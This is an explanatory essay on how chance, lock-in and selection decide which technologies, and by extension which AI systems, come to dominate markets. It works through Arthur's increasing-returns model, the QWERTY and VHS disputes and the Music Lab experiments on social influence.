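# Chance, Lock-in and Selection in Which AI Systems Come to Dominate

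## How one technology comes to dominate its rivals

When several technologies can do the same job, one of them often ends up with most of the market. One explanation is that buyers compared the options and chose the best one. Another is that the winner got ahead early, and its lead made it more attractive to each new buyer until hardly anyone had a reason to choose anything else. Economists have argued over these explanations since the 1980s, using railways, keyboards and power stations as evidence.

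The argument matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems that do similar work can differ in how likely they are to cause serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the system's own unintended actions. A safer design may well reach the market late or come from a small developer. It can still win if the outcome depends on merit and buyers or regulators count safety as part of merit. But if early leads are self-reinforcing, it may arrive too late to win, however good it is.

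In economics, selection is the process by which buyers, developers or rules keep some designs and drop others because of their traits, either through direct choice or because some designs grow faster. Contingency means that an outcome depends on events that could easily have gone otherwise and had little to do with merit. The economic historian Douglas Puffert has traced a clear example in the width of railway track. George Stephenson, the British engineer, learned his trade on a mining tramway near Newcastle whose rails lay 4 feet 8.5 inches apart, and he kept that width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Over half the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's width, although most engineers have favoured a broader one.

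A process is path dependent if where it ends depends on the order of earlier events. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes these processes from those in which it matters only which events occurred and how often, and complains that many writers use the term for anything in which history matters. He also distinguishes short-run outcomes from long-run ones. A company's market share this year may depend heavily on last year's chance events, even if the eventual winner would have been the same without them.

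Lock-in is a state in which a leading technology keeps its place because leaving it is costly, even if a rival is better. It comes in degrees, and the economists Farrell and Klemperer call it "seldom absolute" in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), a survey of the field. Lock-in doesn't prove that a technology won by luck, because one that was bound to win from the start can become just as hard to dislodge.

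### What makes a lead grow

An early lead changes the final result only if it makes the next buyer more likely to pick the leader. In many markets, a lead makes the next buyer less likely to do so. W. Brian Arthur, the economist most closely tied to this subject, gives the example of Norwegian hydroelectricity in *Increasing Returns*. Once builders have used up the best sites, each new dam costs more, so hydropower ends up sharing the market with oil. Economists use the terms positive feedback and increasing returns for cases where success makes further success easier. This feedback has several sources, which do not all behave alike.

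A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) distinguishes direct effects, as with telephones, where each new subscriber is one more person to call, from indirect effects, where more users of a machine attract more people to write software for it. An AI assistant has little direct network effect, since its answers do not improve because a neighbour has an account. It may have more of an indirect effect, through the tools that other companies build around it. In Klemperer's account, a technology's installed base, meaning the users and equipment already committed to it, provides network benefits now and leads people to expect more later. Those expectations can fulfil themselves, because buyers choose the network they think will win.

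Learning by use gives a design with more users more chances to improve, because engineers improve a design by watching it work and fail. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once the planes were flying. Economies of scale also help the larger company, which can spread a large fixed cost over more customers and charge each of them less. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, find significant economies of scale and scope in foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which other products run. They also find fierce competition among the leading developers, so scale alone has not decided which one dominates.

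Switching costs are the money, time, data or habits a user loses by moving to a rival. For a business that uses AI, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists adapted data, workflows, security processes and staff skills as sources of these costs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds that a company which has worked with one family of models can adapt the next member more cheaply, which gives it a reason to stay with that family.

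Switching costs work differently from network effects, though people often group the two together. They discourage existing customers from leaving but do nothing directly to attract new ones, and they can even help an entrant. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which a seller that has many captive customers and must charge everyone the same price does better by keeping the price high than by cutting it to win new customers. Large sellers then tend to lose market share to smaller ones. In a market where most customers are new, high switching costs may therefore protect a leader less than one would guess.

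Multi-homing, the use of two or more competing products at the same time, weakens lock-in further. A company that already sends part of its work to a second AI model can compare the two on its own tasks and move work over gradually, which spreads out the expense and effort of switching.

Writers on AI mention data most often as a source of dominance. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which users generate data, the data improve the system, and the better system attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) turns this loop into a formal model with a tipping point. In this model, the outcome depends on the ratio of how strongly use improves quality to how fast the data lose their value. When the ratio is above a critical level, the industry drifts towards a single supplier, even if no company does anything anticompetitive.

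Others doubt that the loop is so powerful. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improve the product for everybody, from learning within a single user, where the product improves only for that user. Learning across users resembles a network effect, while learning within one user looks much more like a switching cost, since a new user gains nothing from it. *Data-enabled learning*, their shorter article on policy, argues that these effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to produce lock-in.

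Technical change also works against dominance by one system. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) argues that language models improve too quickly for any one of them to hold a stable lead. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points to cheaper computing per answer, smaller models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, as lowering the barriers to entry, though entrants still depend on advanced chips and large cloud providers. Whether one system comes to dominate therefore depends more on how strong the feedbacks are than on which ones are present, and Arthur's model shows why.

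### Arthur's model, step by step

Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that a market with increasing returns would go to whichever firm first got a good start. Economists could not predict which firm that would be from standard theory, because several outcomes were equally consistent with everything the theory took into account. Arthur instead followed purchases one at a time and let chance decide their order. He described this approach in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Four leading journals rejected it over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

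Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when their old machine wears out. Each must immediately choose only one of the two and keep it for good. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A technology's value to a buyer is the buyer's own taste for it plus a bonus for each person who has already adopted it. No company owns either technology, so nobody cuts prices to win customers.

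Puffert's version of the model has convenient numbers.

| Type of buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Prefers B | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

Suppose the first buyer values A at 10 and B at 8, and so buys A. The second buyer values A at 8.1 and B at 10, and so buys B. In these early stages everyone follows personal taste, and A's lead over B follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with each buyer as if decided by a coin toss.

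Once the walk gives A a lead of 21, a buyer who prefers B gives up 2 units of taste by choosing A but gains 2.1 from its larger number of earlier adopters, so that buyer chooses A. The lead grows to 22, the next such buyer has even more reason to choose A, and nobody buys B again. The same happens in reverse if B gets 21 ahead. In general, a technology's lead has to exceed the gap in taste divided by the bonus per adopter, which here is 2 divided by 0.1, or 20. At a lead of exactly 20, buyers who prefer the trailing technology are indifferent, and are assumed to stick with their favourite.

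Lock-in takes 441 arrivals on average. If the lead is d, the next arrival makes it d + 1 or d − 1 with equal chance, and the squares of those two numbers average d² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by one per arrival on average, and the walk stops when it reaches 21², or 441. Lock-in is certain to happen eventually, and A and B are equally likely to win.

The order in which buyers arrive can decide which technology dominates. Suppose thirty buyers prefer A and thirty prefer B. If the first twenty-one to arrive all prefer A, all sixty will buy A. If the first twenty-one all prefer B, all sixty will buy B, even though the buyers and their tastes are the same in both cases.

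Without the bonus, each type goes on buying its favourite, chance runs of one type average out, and the market settles at half and half. If adoption makes a technology less attractive, as with the Norwegian dams, buyers avoid whichever one gets too far ahead, and the shares again settle at half each. Small early events have a permanent effect only under increasing returns. In that case, an observer who knew every buyer's tastes but not the order in which they arrived still could not predict the winner.

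The result is also hard to reverse. When A leads by 100, even a buyer who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 8 to choose it, and the figure rises with every sale. Arthur concluded that a small push from government can decide the contest while the lead is still fluctuating, but has no effect later. Scott Page's retrospective on the 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, says that the article made the belief that markets choose the best technology conditional.

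Arthur acknowledged that the model leaves out a good deal. In one of his variations, which matters especially for a technology that is still changing, the gains from further adoption eventually run out. The lead needed for lock-in may then grow faster than either technology can build a lead by chance, and the two can share the market indefinitely.

### How much room is there for luck?

With buyers split evenly, neither technology is better in any overall sense, so the model so far has nothing to say about merit. Let 55% of buyers prefer A instead. The coin is now slightly biased. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical treatment of the same set-up, takes the answer from an old problem about gamblers who play until one of them is broke. When both technologies start from nothing and need the same lead, it simplifies to this:

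chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + (q/p)ⁿ)

Here p is the share of buyers who prefer A, q is the share who prefer B, and n is the lead at which everyone starts buying the leader. With p at 0.55, q at 0.45 and n at 21, A wins about 98.5% of the time. If the bonus per adopter rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, a lead of 5 is enough for lock-in. A then wins only about 73% of the time, and B, the less popular technology, takes the whole market in the remaining cases.

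| Bonus per earlier adopter | Lead that produces lock-in | Chance that A wins | Average arrivals before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 98.5% | 204 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 90% | 88 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 73% | 23 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 65% | 9 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 55% | 1 |

When feedback is weak, a couple of hundred buyers choose by their own preferences before the market locks in, and in a group that large the technology preferred by 55% of buyers is nearly always ahead. When feedback is strong, the market locks in after only a handful of buyers, and the minority's choice may easily be ahead at that point. In the last row, the market locks in after the first buyer, whose choice determines everyone else's.

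The size of A's advantage also matters. With the bonus still at 0.1, A's chance falls to about 70% if only 51% of buyers prefer it, but is above 99.9% if 60% do. A slim majority under weak feedback therefore gives A roughly the same chance as a clearer majority under strong feedback. Luck and merit both play a part in any single market, so it is better to ask how large the advantage was relative to the feedback than to ask which of the two decided the outcome.

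The same mathematics applies when a technology arrives late. Suppose 55% of buyers prefer A, the bonus is 0.1, and B is already 10 adopters ahead when A goes on sale. A still wins 89% of the time. Its chance falls steeply as B's lead grows further, to 70% at 15 adopters, 18% at 20 and zero at 21. With the bonus at 0.5, a lead of just 4 adopters cuts A's chance to 21%.

These percentages should not be taken too literally, because real buyers come in more than two types and nobody has measured a "bonus per adopter" for AI systems in units like these. It also matters little which product wins in this example. If B takes the whole market, the average buyer's taste for the product is 8.9 instead of 9.1. Arthur needed a different example to show a much worse product winning.

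### When is a bad winner a failure?

In that second example all buyers are alike. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 for every ten adopters. B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone after that. If they had all taken B instead, it would have been the better product beyond thirty adopters, and after ninety it would have been worth 31 against A's 19.

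A wins every time the market is rerun, whatever order adopters arrive in, so the market locks in to an inferior technology without chance playing any part. This supports Page's point that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this line of work, asked in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) who is supposed to know the numbers. If everybody knows them, and each adopter's benefit depends on how many people eventually adopt, everybody can see that B will be better in a large market and can choose it from the start. If early adopters never share in the later gains, a sensible buyer would rather wait, so someone has to pay people to adopt first.

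An owner could do that by selling B below cost at first and recovering the loss later. Across 100 adopters, the payoffs total 1,450 for A and 1,750 for B. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, apparently by counting one step too many.) With either figure, B's owner can spend more on early customers than A's owner can.

This is a good argument, and it shows how much depends on Arthur's assumption that nobody owns the technologies. Klemperer accepts that companies compete for early customers in this way and that the competition can correct the bias towards whatever looks good first. But he thinks late developers more often struggle, because early adopters' preferences count for more than those of later adopters. The remedy also favours technologies with a rich owner over those that nobody owns, and it requires somebody to know in advance that B will turn out better.

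Liebowitz and Margolis sorted path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm. Their example is a person who parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life. In the second, the choice lasts and turns out to be worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known this when the choice was made. Railway gauge mostly fits the second degree. Engineers today would pick a broader track if they could start again, but they do not think the gain would repay the cost of conversion. In the third, a better outcome was known and within reach, at the time or later, and people still failed to get it.

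Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as an economic failure. The first involves no loss, and although people may regret the outcome in the second, no buyer or government could have chosen better with the knowledge of the day. When conversion would cost more than it brings in, keeping the existing technology is the right decision. Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of organising the change in that calculation, along with the cost of new track and machines. By that test they found no convincing documented case of the third degree, not even the typewriter keyboard, where they had disputed the economic historian Paul David's account since 1990.

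Puffert thinks this strict test is useful for judging government policy but much less so for understanding history. His example is the small coal wagons that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. One historian estimated that replacing them would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulations obliged the railways either to haul them or to pay compensation, so the railways could not collect enough of the gain to make replacement worthwhile. The small wagons disappeared only after the state had nationalised both industries. This looks like a third-degree case, though nobody has worked out whether changing the ownership rules sooner would have cost less than it saved, as the strict definition requires.

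The three degrees classify mistakes by whether someone could have avoided them, not by how much damage they do. If a society settles on a dangerous technology because nobody yet understood the danger, the path dependence is only second-degree, but the technology is no less dangerous. David made a related point in the 1980s when he argued that lock-in may come too quickly, before anyone has learned how good the alternatives are. Where knowledge is poor and feedback is strong, it may be worth keeping several designs in use for longer, even if doing so is less efficient.

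### Four questions for any case

Anyone who wants to know why a technology won has to reason back from the history, including what the alternatives were, because real markets don't come with a table of payoffs. We learn little about luck or merit from a winner that had no serious rival, and a rival that existed only on paper is hard to judge because it never had the chance to improve through use.

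A technology's lead over its rivals might come from network effects, learning, scale, switching costs, data or some mixture of these, and the source affects how long the lead should last. If customers gain nothing from one another's choices and can leave easily, a large market share does not by itself show that the technology is locked in.

To decide whether the winner was better, one has to ask for whom, and judge by both what people knew at the time and what they know now, because that distinction separates the second and third degrees of path dependence. The winner's popularity can't serve as evidence, because in Arthur's model popularity is part of what makes a product attractive.

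The last question is whether a better rival later displaced the leader. If one did, its advantage was large enough to overcome the leader's hold, and the size of that advantage gives a rough idea of how much better a rival must be. If none did, either no better rival appeared or one appeared but was kept out. Only the answers to the other three questions can distinguish these two cases.

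## The QWERTY keyboard and the VHS cassette

Economists have argued more about the typewriter keyboard than about any other supposed case of lock-in. The standard layout, QWERTY, is named after the first six letters of its top row, and people still type on it more than a century after the machine it was designed for went out of production. Writers often pair the keyboard with the contest between two home videocassette formats, Betamax from Sony and VHS from the Victor Company of Japan (JVC), and usually say that the better design lost both times.

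### How QWERTY got ahead

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Each key swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see the print. If a bar stuck, every further stroke printed the same letter, and the typist found out only after lifting the carriage. Sholes started with the keys in alphabetical order and spent several years rearranging them to reduce jams. In 1873 his backer, James Densmore, arranged for the arms maker Remington to manufacture the machine, and Remington's mechanics made the last changes to the layout.

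David (1985) pointed out in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that this gave QWERTY only a slender lead. There were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals such as the Hammond and the Blickensderfer had no swinging bars and used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of such machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

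David's explanation starts with touch typing, which its pioneers developed on Remington's keyboard and which spread from the late 1880s. A typewriter was now worth much more to an office that could hire someone who knew its layout, so each new QWERTY typist gave offices a reason to buy QWERTY machines, and each machine sold gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Employers had little reason to pay for training on another layout, since a trained typist could take the skill to another firm.

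The training was also hard to reverse. As typewriter engineering improved, it became cheaper for makers to change a machine's layout, while the cost of retraining the country's typists rose with their number. So the makers adapted their machines to the typists.

David compared the process to drawing balls from an urn and returning each with another of the same colour. In the version he used, one colour eventually fills almost the whole urn, much as one technology takes the market in Arthur's model. He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

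That sentence makes two claims, that early events settled the layout and that the layout was bad. For the second, David relied on US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a layout by August Dvorak and William Dealey, who received the patent for it in 1936 (Library of Congress, 2023). The Navy had reported that retraining a typist on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

### How much faster is Dvorak?

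Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". They aimed much of their criticism at the Navy's study. Economists had cited it for years, but Liebowitz and Margolis could not find it in any library they tried. They eventually got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts, as they describe in *Typing Errors* (1996), a version for general readers published in Reason magazine.

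The Navy had retrained fourteen typists on Dvorak's layout for two hours a day. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others, who started at 29 words a minute, practised on QWERTY and gained 28%.

But the Navy measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak group it compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three of those typists had scored zero at the start. Averaging in later tests raised the group's starting speed, and Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this alone cut its measured improvement by almost half. The report also left out how the Navy had chosen the typists. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak ran the experiment and owned the patent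 on the Dvorak keyboard.

Strong ran his own test for the General Services Administration, a US government agency, which published the results in 1956. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old QWERTY speed. Strong then gave them further training, while ten QWERTY typists of similar skill practised on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster, and Strong advised the government not to switch.

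Strong's experiment was much better than the Navy's, though it involved only twenty people. Strong was also asking whether to retrain typists who already knew QWERTY, not which layout a beginner should learn. In two smaller retraining studies in the 1970s, typists were roughly back to their old speeds after about 100 hours. Six typists at Western Electric finished 2.6% faster, while those at Oregon State University reached at most 97.6% of their old speed. Neither study had a comparison group practising on QWERTY.

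Nearly every skilled typist learned on QWERTY, which makes it hard to compare the layout fairly with Dvorak's. *How bad is QWERTY really?*, a review of the evidence, describes two attempts to solve this problem. In 1975 Kinkead timed 22 people on standard typing tests, recorded how long they took over each pair of keys, and calculated that the same text would take 2.6% less time with the letters in Dvorak's positions. In 2014 Cho had 15 people type scrambled words on a QWERTY keyboard, so that their fingers made the movements that real words require on Dvorak's. Twelve of them typed these words faster than scrambled words that kept QWERTY's movements, and the average difference was around 5%.

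A more direct comparison, *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, tested eight experienced typists on common letter pairs on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4.0% faster. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman gave Puffert the highest estimate from a serious source, about 10%. So Dvorak's layout is probably a few per cent faster for someone who has mastered it. All these measurements come from small groups, and several rely on calculation or artificial text, but none is close to the 20 to 40% that Apple advertised in the 1980s.

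### Contests and typing schools

Popular accounts often credit QWERTY's victory to a typing contest in Cincinnati on 25 July 1888. Frank McGurrin, typing on a Remington, beat Louis Traub, who used the Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout. In these accounts, McGurrin was the only touch typist in the world and Traub hunted for each key. Yasuoka (2016) corrects both the story and the spelling of Traub's name, which many books give as Taub. Traub typed with eight fingers, and the contest was not the first of its kind.

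Liebowitz and Margolis found many other contests and demonstrations in the *New York Times* of 1888 and 1889, which showed the public that a typist could be fast without QWERTY. About a week after Cincinnati, McGurrin won in New York with 95.8 words a minute to May Orr's 95.2. The following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard, and George McBride, blindfolded, reached 129 on the same make of machine.

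This refutes the popular story, but the contest was only a small part of David's argument. As Puffert points out, David's argument was about schools and manuals, which taught touch typing on QWERTY before other keyboards, and Liebowitz and Margolis never answered it. They suggested that a maker with a better keyboard could have trained typists and supplied them with its machines. This was possible, and makers did run placement services for typists as late as 1923, but Liebowitz and Margolis did not show that any maker offered such training in the years when QWERTY took over. McBride proved that a person could touch-type on a Caligraph, but an office manager also needed to find typists to hire.

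Better evidence for the influence of trained typists comes from the time when Dvorak's keyboard was new. Time reported that Remington, Royal and Underwood had all built machines with the layout but were reluctant to put them on general sale, because millions of typists had trained on the existing one. Another report in Time put total sales at only 1,000. The machines themselves were not much of an obstacle, since converting an old typewriter cost about $5 in the 1930s. Whatever gave QWERTY its start, the number of typists trained on it was by then discouraging manufacturers from selling an alternative, much as David described.

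### What the layout did for the first machines

David treated QWERTY as an awkward leftover from an early mechanical problem. The economist Neil Kay checked how well it had solved that problem. Type bars tended to jam when two adjacent bars rose one after the other. With 26 letters and only 44 bars, some letters had to be adjacent, so the best solution was to pair letters that seldom follow each other in English.

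*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports Kay's count of how often a typist copying Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, would strike neighbouring typebars in succession. The count is 146 with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak's layout on the same machine, and it would be higher still with the keys in alphabetical order. QWERTY was therefore clearly better than Dvorak's layout on a typewriter of the 1870s.

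Galbraith and Kay also went through about 600 of Densmore's letters and papers. These papers don't support the common belief that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. Sholes worried a great deal about speed, and once calculated how many words a minute a typist would lose to a delay of a twelfth of a second per letter. In 1872 Densmore wrote that the latest keyboard change made "but little or no difference" to him once he was used to it, though he thought it better for all the machines to be alike.

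The papers otherwise contain very little about the layout, and Galbraith and Kay take this as a sign that the partners were guarding a trade secret. The partners' 1878 patent shows QWERTY in a drawing but claims only the mechanism. This part of the argument is speculative. Galbraith and Kay acknowledge that the keyboard would have been one technical fix among many at the time, which would explain the gap in the papers just as well.

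They also reject the idea that path dependence accounts for QWERTY's survival, since anyone can now change a computer's layout in software and hardly anyone does. But software only removes the need to buy a new keyboard. The user still has to relearn how to type, which was the obstacle David stressed. Galbraith and Kay add that QWERTY often makes typists alternate hands, which speeds up typing. They checked only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common three-letter sequences, which is weak evidence compared with the timed comparisons.

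Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that foreign versions such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ are each well adapted to local needs. But these are all small changes to Sholes's arrangement. They suggest that makers could improve a layout they had inherited, and are little evidence of what they would have chosen from scratch.

Kay's work does change the first half of the story. Sholes and Densmore kept QWERTY because it worked better on their machine than the alphabetical order they had started with, which is selection in the ordinary sense. In the 1890s, makers began selling typewriters that printed where the typist could see, and the old spacing of letters mattered less on these machines. Remington stopped making the older kind in 1915, and by then too many people had learned its keyboard for anyone to gain much by changing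 it.

### How VHS overtook Betamax

The early leader in video recorders lost. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, and JVC followed with VHS in 1976. Both machines descended from the same Sony design, but neither could play the other's tapes. According to *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), Betamax took 58% of the market in 1975–77 and fell behind VHS in 1978. Its sales kept rising for another six years, but its share fell every year. In 1984 VHS outsold it four to one, and by the end of the decade Sony's side had stopped making Betamax machines. Sony itself turned to VHS recorders in 1988, according to a teaching case from NYU Stern.

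Sony's early market share mattered little because most of the eventual buyers had not yet bought a recorder. Japanese factories were making over a million recorders a year by 1978, and output doubled annually until 1981. Unlike the technologies in Arthur's model, each format also had an owner that could recruit allies.

Sony did a poor job of recruiting other companies to support Betamax. When it showed the format to the American company RCA in September 1974, the tape ran for only one hour. RCA had just tested 200 of its own recorders with customers and decided that two hours was the minimum. Matsushita, the giant Japanese manufacturer that owned JVC, raised the same objection in December. By then Sony was preparing its factory and was reluctant to change the design. In 1975 it refused Hitachi a licence, and it generally refused to build machines for other companies to sell under their own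 names.

JVC, by contrast, supplied finished machines to partners that could not yet make their own, and let them help develop the format. By the end of 1976 it had signed up Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi as well as Matsushita, even though Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had favoured Sony in talks over a common standard. Most of the big European brands soon followed. In the United States, the companies that backed VHS had sold 49% of colour televisions in 1976, compared with 41% for Sony's group. In Japan they had sold nearly 60%, compared with 37%.

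RCA then asked for a machine that could record a whole football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers, who doubled the playing time to four hours within two months. In March 1977 it agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 machines by the end of the year. By 1978 the VHS group had about two-thirds of Japan's capacity to make recorders.

In the 1980s, video rental shops stocked more films in the format that more customers owned, and new buyers chose the format with more films. Many accounts, including one by Arthur, explain VHS's win this way, but VHS was already well ahead by then. Cusumano and colleagues think rental eliminated Betamax, which might otherwise have survived as a second format. The prospect of rental may have mattered earlier. Rosenbloom told Puffert that companies had chosen which format to back in the 1970s largely because they foresaw a market in recorded films and so expected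 one format to dominate.

When Betamax's defeat became certain is less clear than the rental story suggests. In *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, Park (2004) studied the American market and found that Sony's countermoves only temporarily interrupted the trend to VHS. But when he simulated other ways the contest could have gone, he found no critical mass beyond which the result was irreversible.

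### Was Betamax better?

Cusumano and colleagues compared the models that the main producers brought out over ten years.

| Feature | Betamax | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| Recording time at launch | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Recording time after the first improvement | 2 hours, within five months of the VHS launch | 4 hours, in Matsushita's 1977 machine for RCA |
| Picture | Possibly better | No better than Betamax |
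| Price of basic models | Similar | Similar |
| New features | First with wireless remote control and hi-fi sound | First with slow motion and a portable recorder |
| Cassette | Smaller | Larger, with room for more tape |

They concluded that neither format ever had more than a brief advantage in features, price or picture quality. Liebowitz disagrees, arguing that the larger cassette gave VHS a permanent advantage. It held more tape, so for any given playing time the recorder could run the tape faster, which gives a better picture. On this view, Betamax achieved the slightly sharper image that people remember by giving up recording time. JVC's engineers objected to Matsushita's four-hour mode because of the same trade-off, saying that the longer recording time would spoil the picture.

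In 1976, someone who wanted to record a film while out had good reason to prefer VHS, because a one-hour Betamax tape would run out halfway through, though someone who cared mainly about the picture might have preferred Betamax. Other manufacturers liked the VHS machine because it had fewer parts and was easier to assemble, and because JVC would supply it. Sony's refusal to build recorders for Hitachi had nothing to do with how well Betamax worked at home, and another management might have decided differently. To that extent contingency helped VHS, even though every company was acting deliberately.

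### Better for whom?

The historical record leaves little doubt that QWERTY and VHS kept and extended their leads. Whether either was the worse design is still in dispute, and for the keyboard the answer depends on who is choosing. If Dvorak's layout is 5% faster, a beginner who has to learn one of the two is better off learning Dvorak, provided Dvorak keyboards are easy to find. People who already know QWERTY have to weigh that gain against the time spent retraining. At an hour of typing a day, a 5% gain saves about 18 hours a year, so it would take over five years to recover the hundred hours or more that Strong's typists needed to retrain.

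If the 5% is right and Strong's less favourable result is wrong, a full-time typist working six hours a day would recover the hours spent retraining in about a year and a half. An employer who paid for the retraining would lose the benefit if the typist left before then. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that switching would cost more than it is worth, as well as a modest version of David's claim, that history has left people with a somewhat less efficient keyboard than they could have had. Both claims can be right because Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of switching, while David compares only the keyboards themselves.

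## Experiments that run the same market many times

People still argue about the QWERTY keyboard and the videocassette partly because each market ran only once. But an experimenter can set up several copies of a market with the same products and similar customers, keep them apart and compare the results. If different products win in different copies, the products' merits can't explain the difference, whereas luck probably had little to do with the outcome if the same product wins every time.

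Repeating a market does not show whether the winning product was the best one, because a market can settle on an inferior product every time, as in Arthur's second example. To find that out, the experimenter needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on which product won.

### Eight copies of a music chart

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) used a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs and download any they liked for free. Most of the 14,341 participants came from Bolt, a site popular with teenagers and young adults. Each song was by a different obscure band. The researchers checked the bands' obscurity by showing the list to a student radio DJ and Bolt's music editor, neither of whom recognised any band or song.

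The site randomly assigned a fifth of new participants to a control group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. About 700 people took part in each world, and about 1,400 in the control group.

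The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different participants, between October 2004 and March 2005. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second time, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the control group. This reflects only what these particular listeners liked when they chose on their own, but the download counts could not have influenced it.

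To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which is based on the average gap in market share between two songs. It runs from 0, when all songs do equally well, to 1, when one song gets all the downloads. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the difference in each song's market share across all 28 possible pairs of worlds, then averaged the results for all 48 songs. For example, a song with 6% of downloads in one world and 2% in another has a difference of 4 percentage points for that pair. Two groups of listeners will differ a little even without social influence, so the researchers also randomly split the control group in half 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves.

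In both experiments, Salganik and colleagues found more inequality in each of the eight worlds than in the control group. The worlds also differed from one another more than the two halves of the control group did. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the site ranked the songs by popularity. The listeners and songs were alike in every world, so knowing more about either could not have removed this extra unpredictability.

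Quality still limited the effect of luck. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the top five in quality had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five, according to Watts (2007), in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* That is about five times its chance in a random draw.

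The typical participant listened to only one of the 48 songs and downloaded none. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but made no material difference to whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. A good song could therefore fail because too few people had listened to it, even though its popularity did not change how useful it was to anyone. This means that chance early choices can matter in a market without any network effect, if customers have more options than they can try.

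### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts then tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, they inverted the download counts so that songs people had liked appeared unpopular and songs they had ignored appeared to be hits. The false information was self-fulfilling for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

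Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, re-examined the data from both studies and found that better songs had been regaining popularity, and apparently still were when the experiments stopped. An inferior option keeps its lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first arrivals pick it. If a second group of the same size gives equal weight to its own taste and to A's popularity, 55% of its members will choose A. That is still a majority, but it brings A's overall share down to 75%. The next arrivals then choose A only 45% of the time, and its share keeps falling, even though popularity influences everyone's choice.

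Van de Rijt also ran a longer experiment than the earlier ones, again giving inferior options a false lead. The better option eventually came out ahead in every trial.

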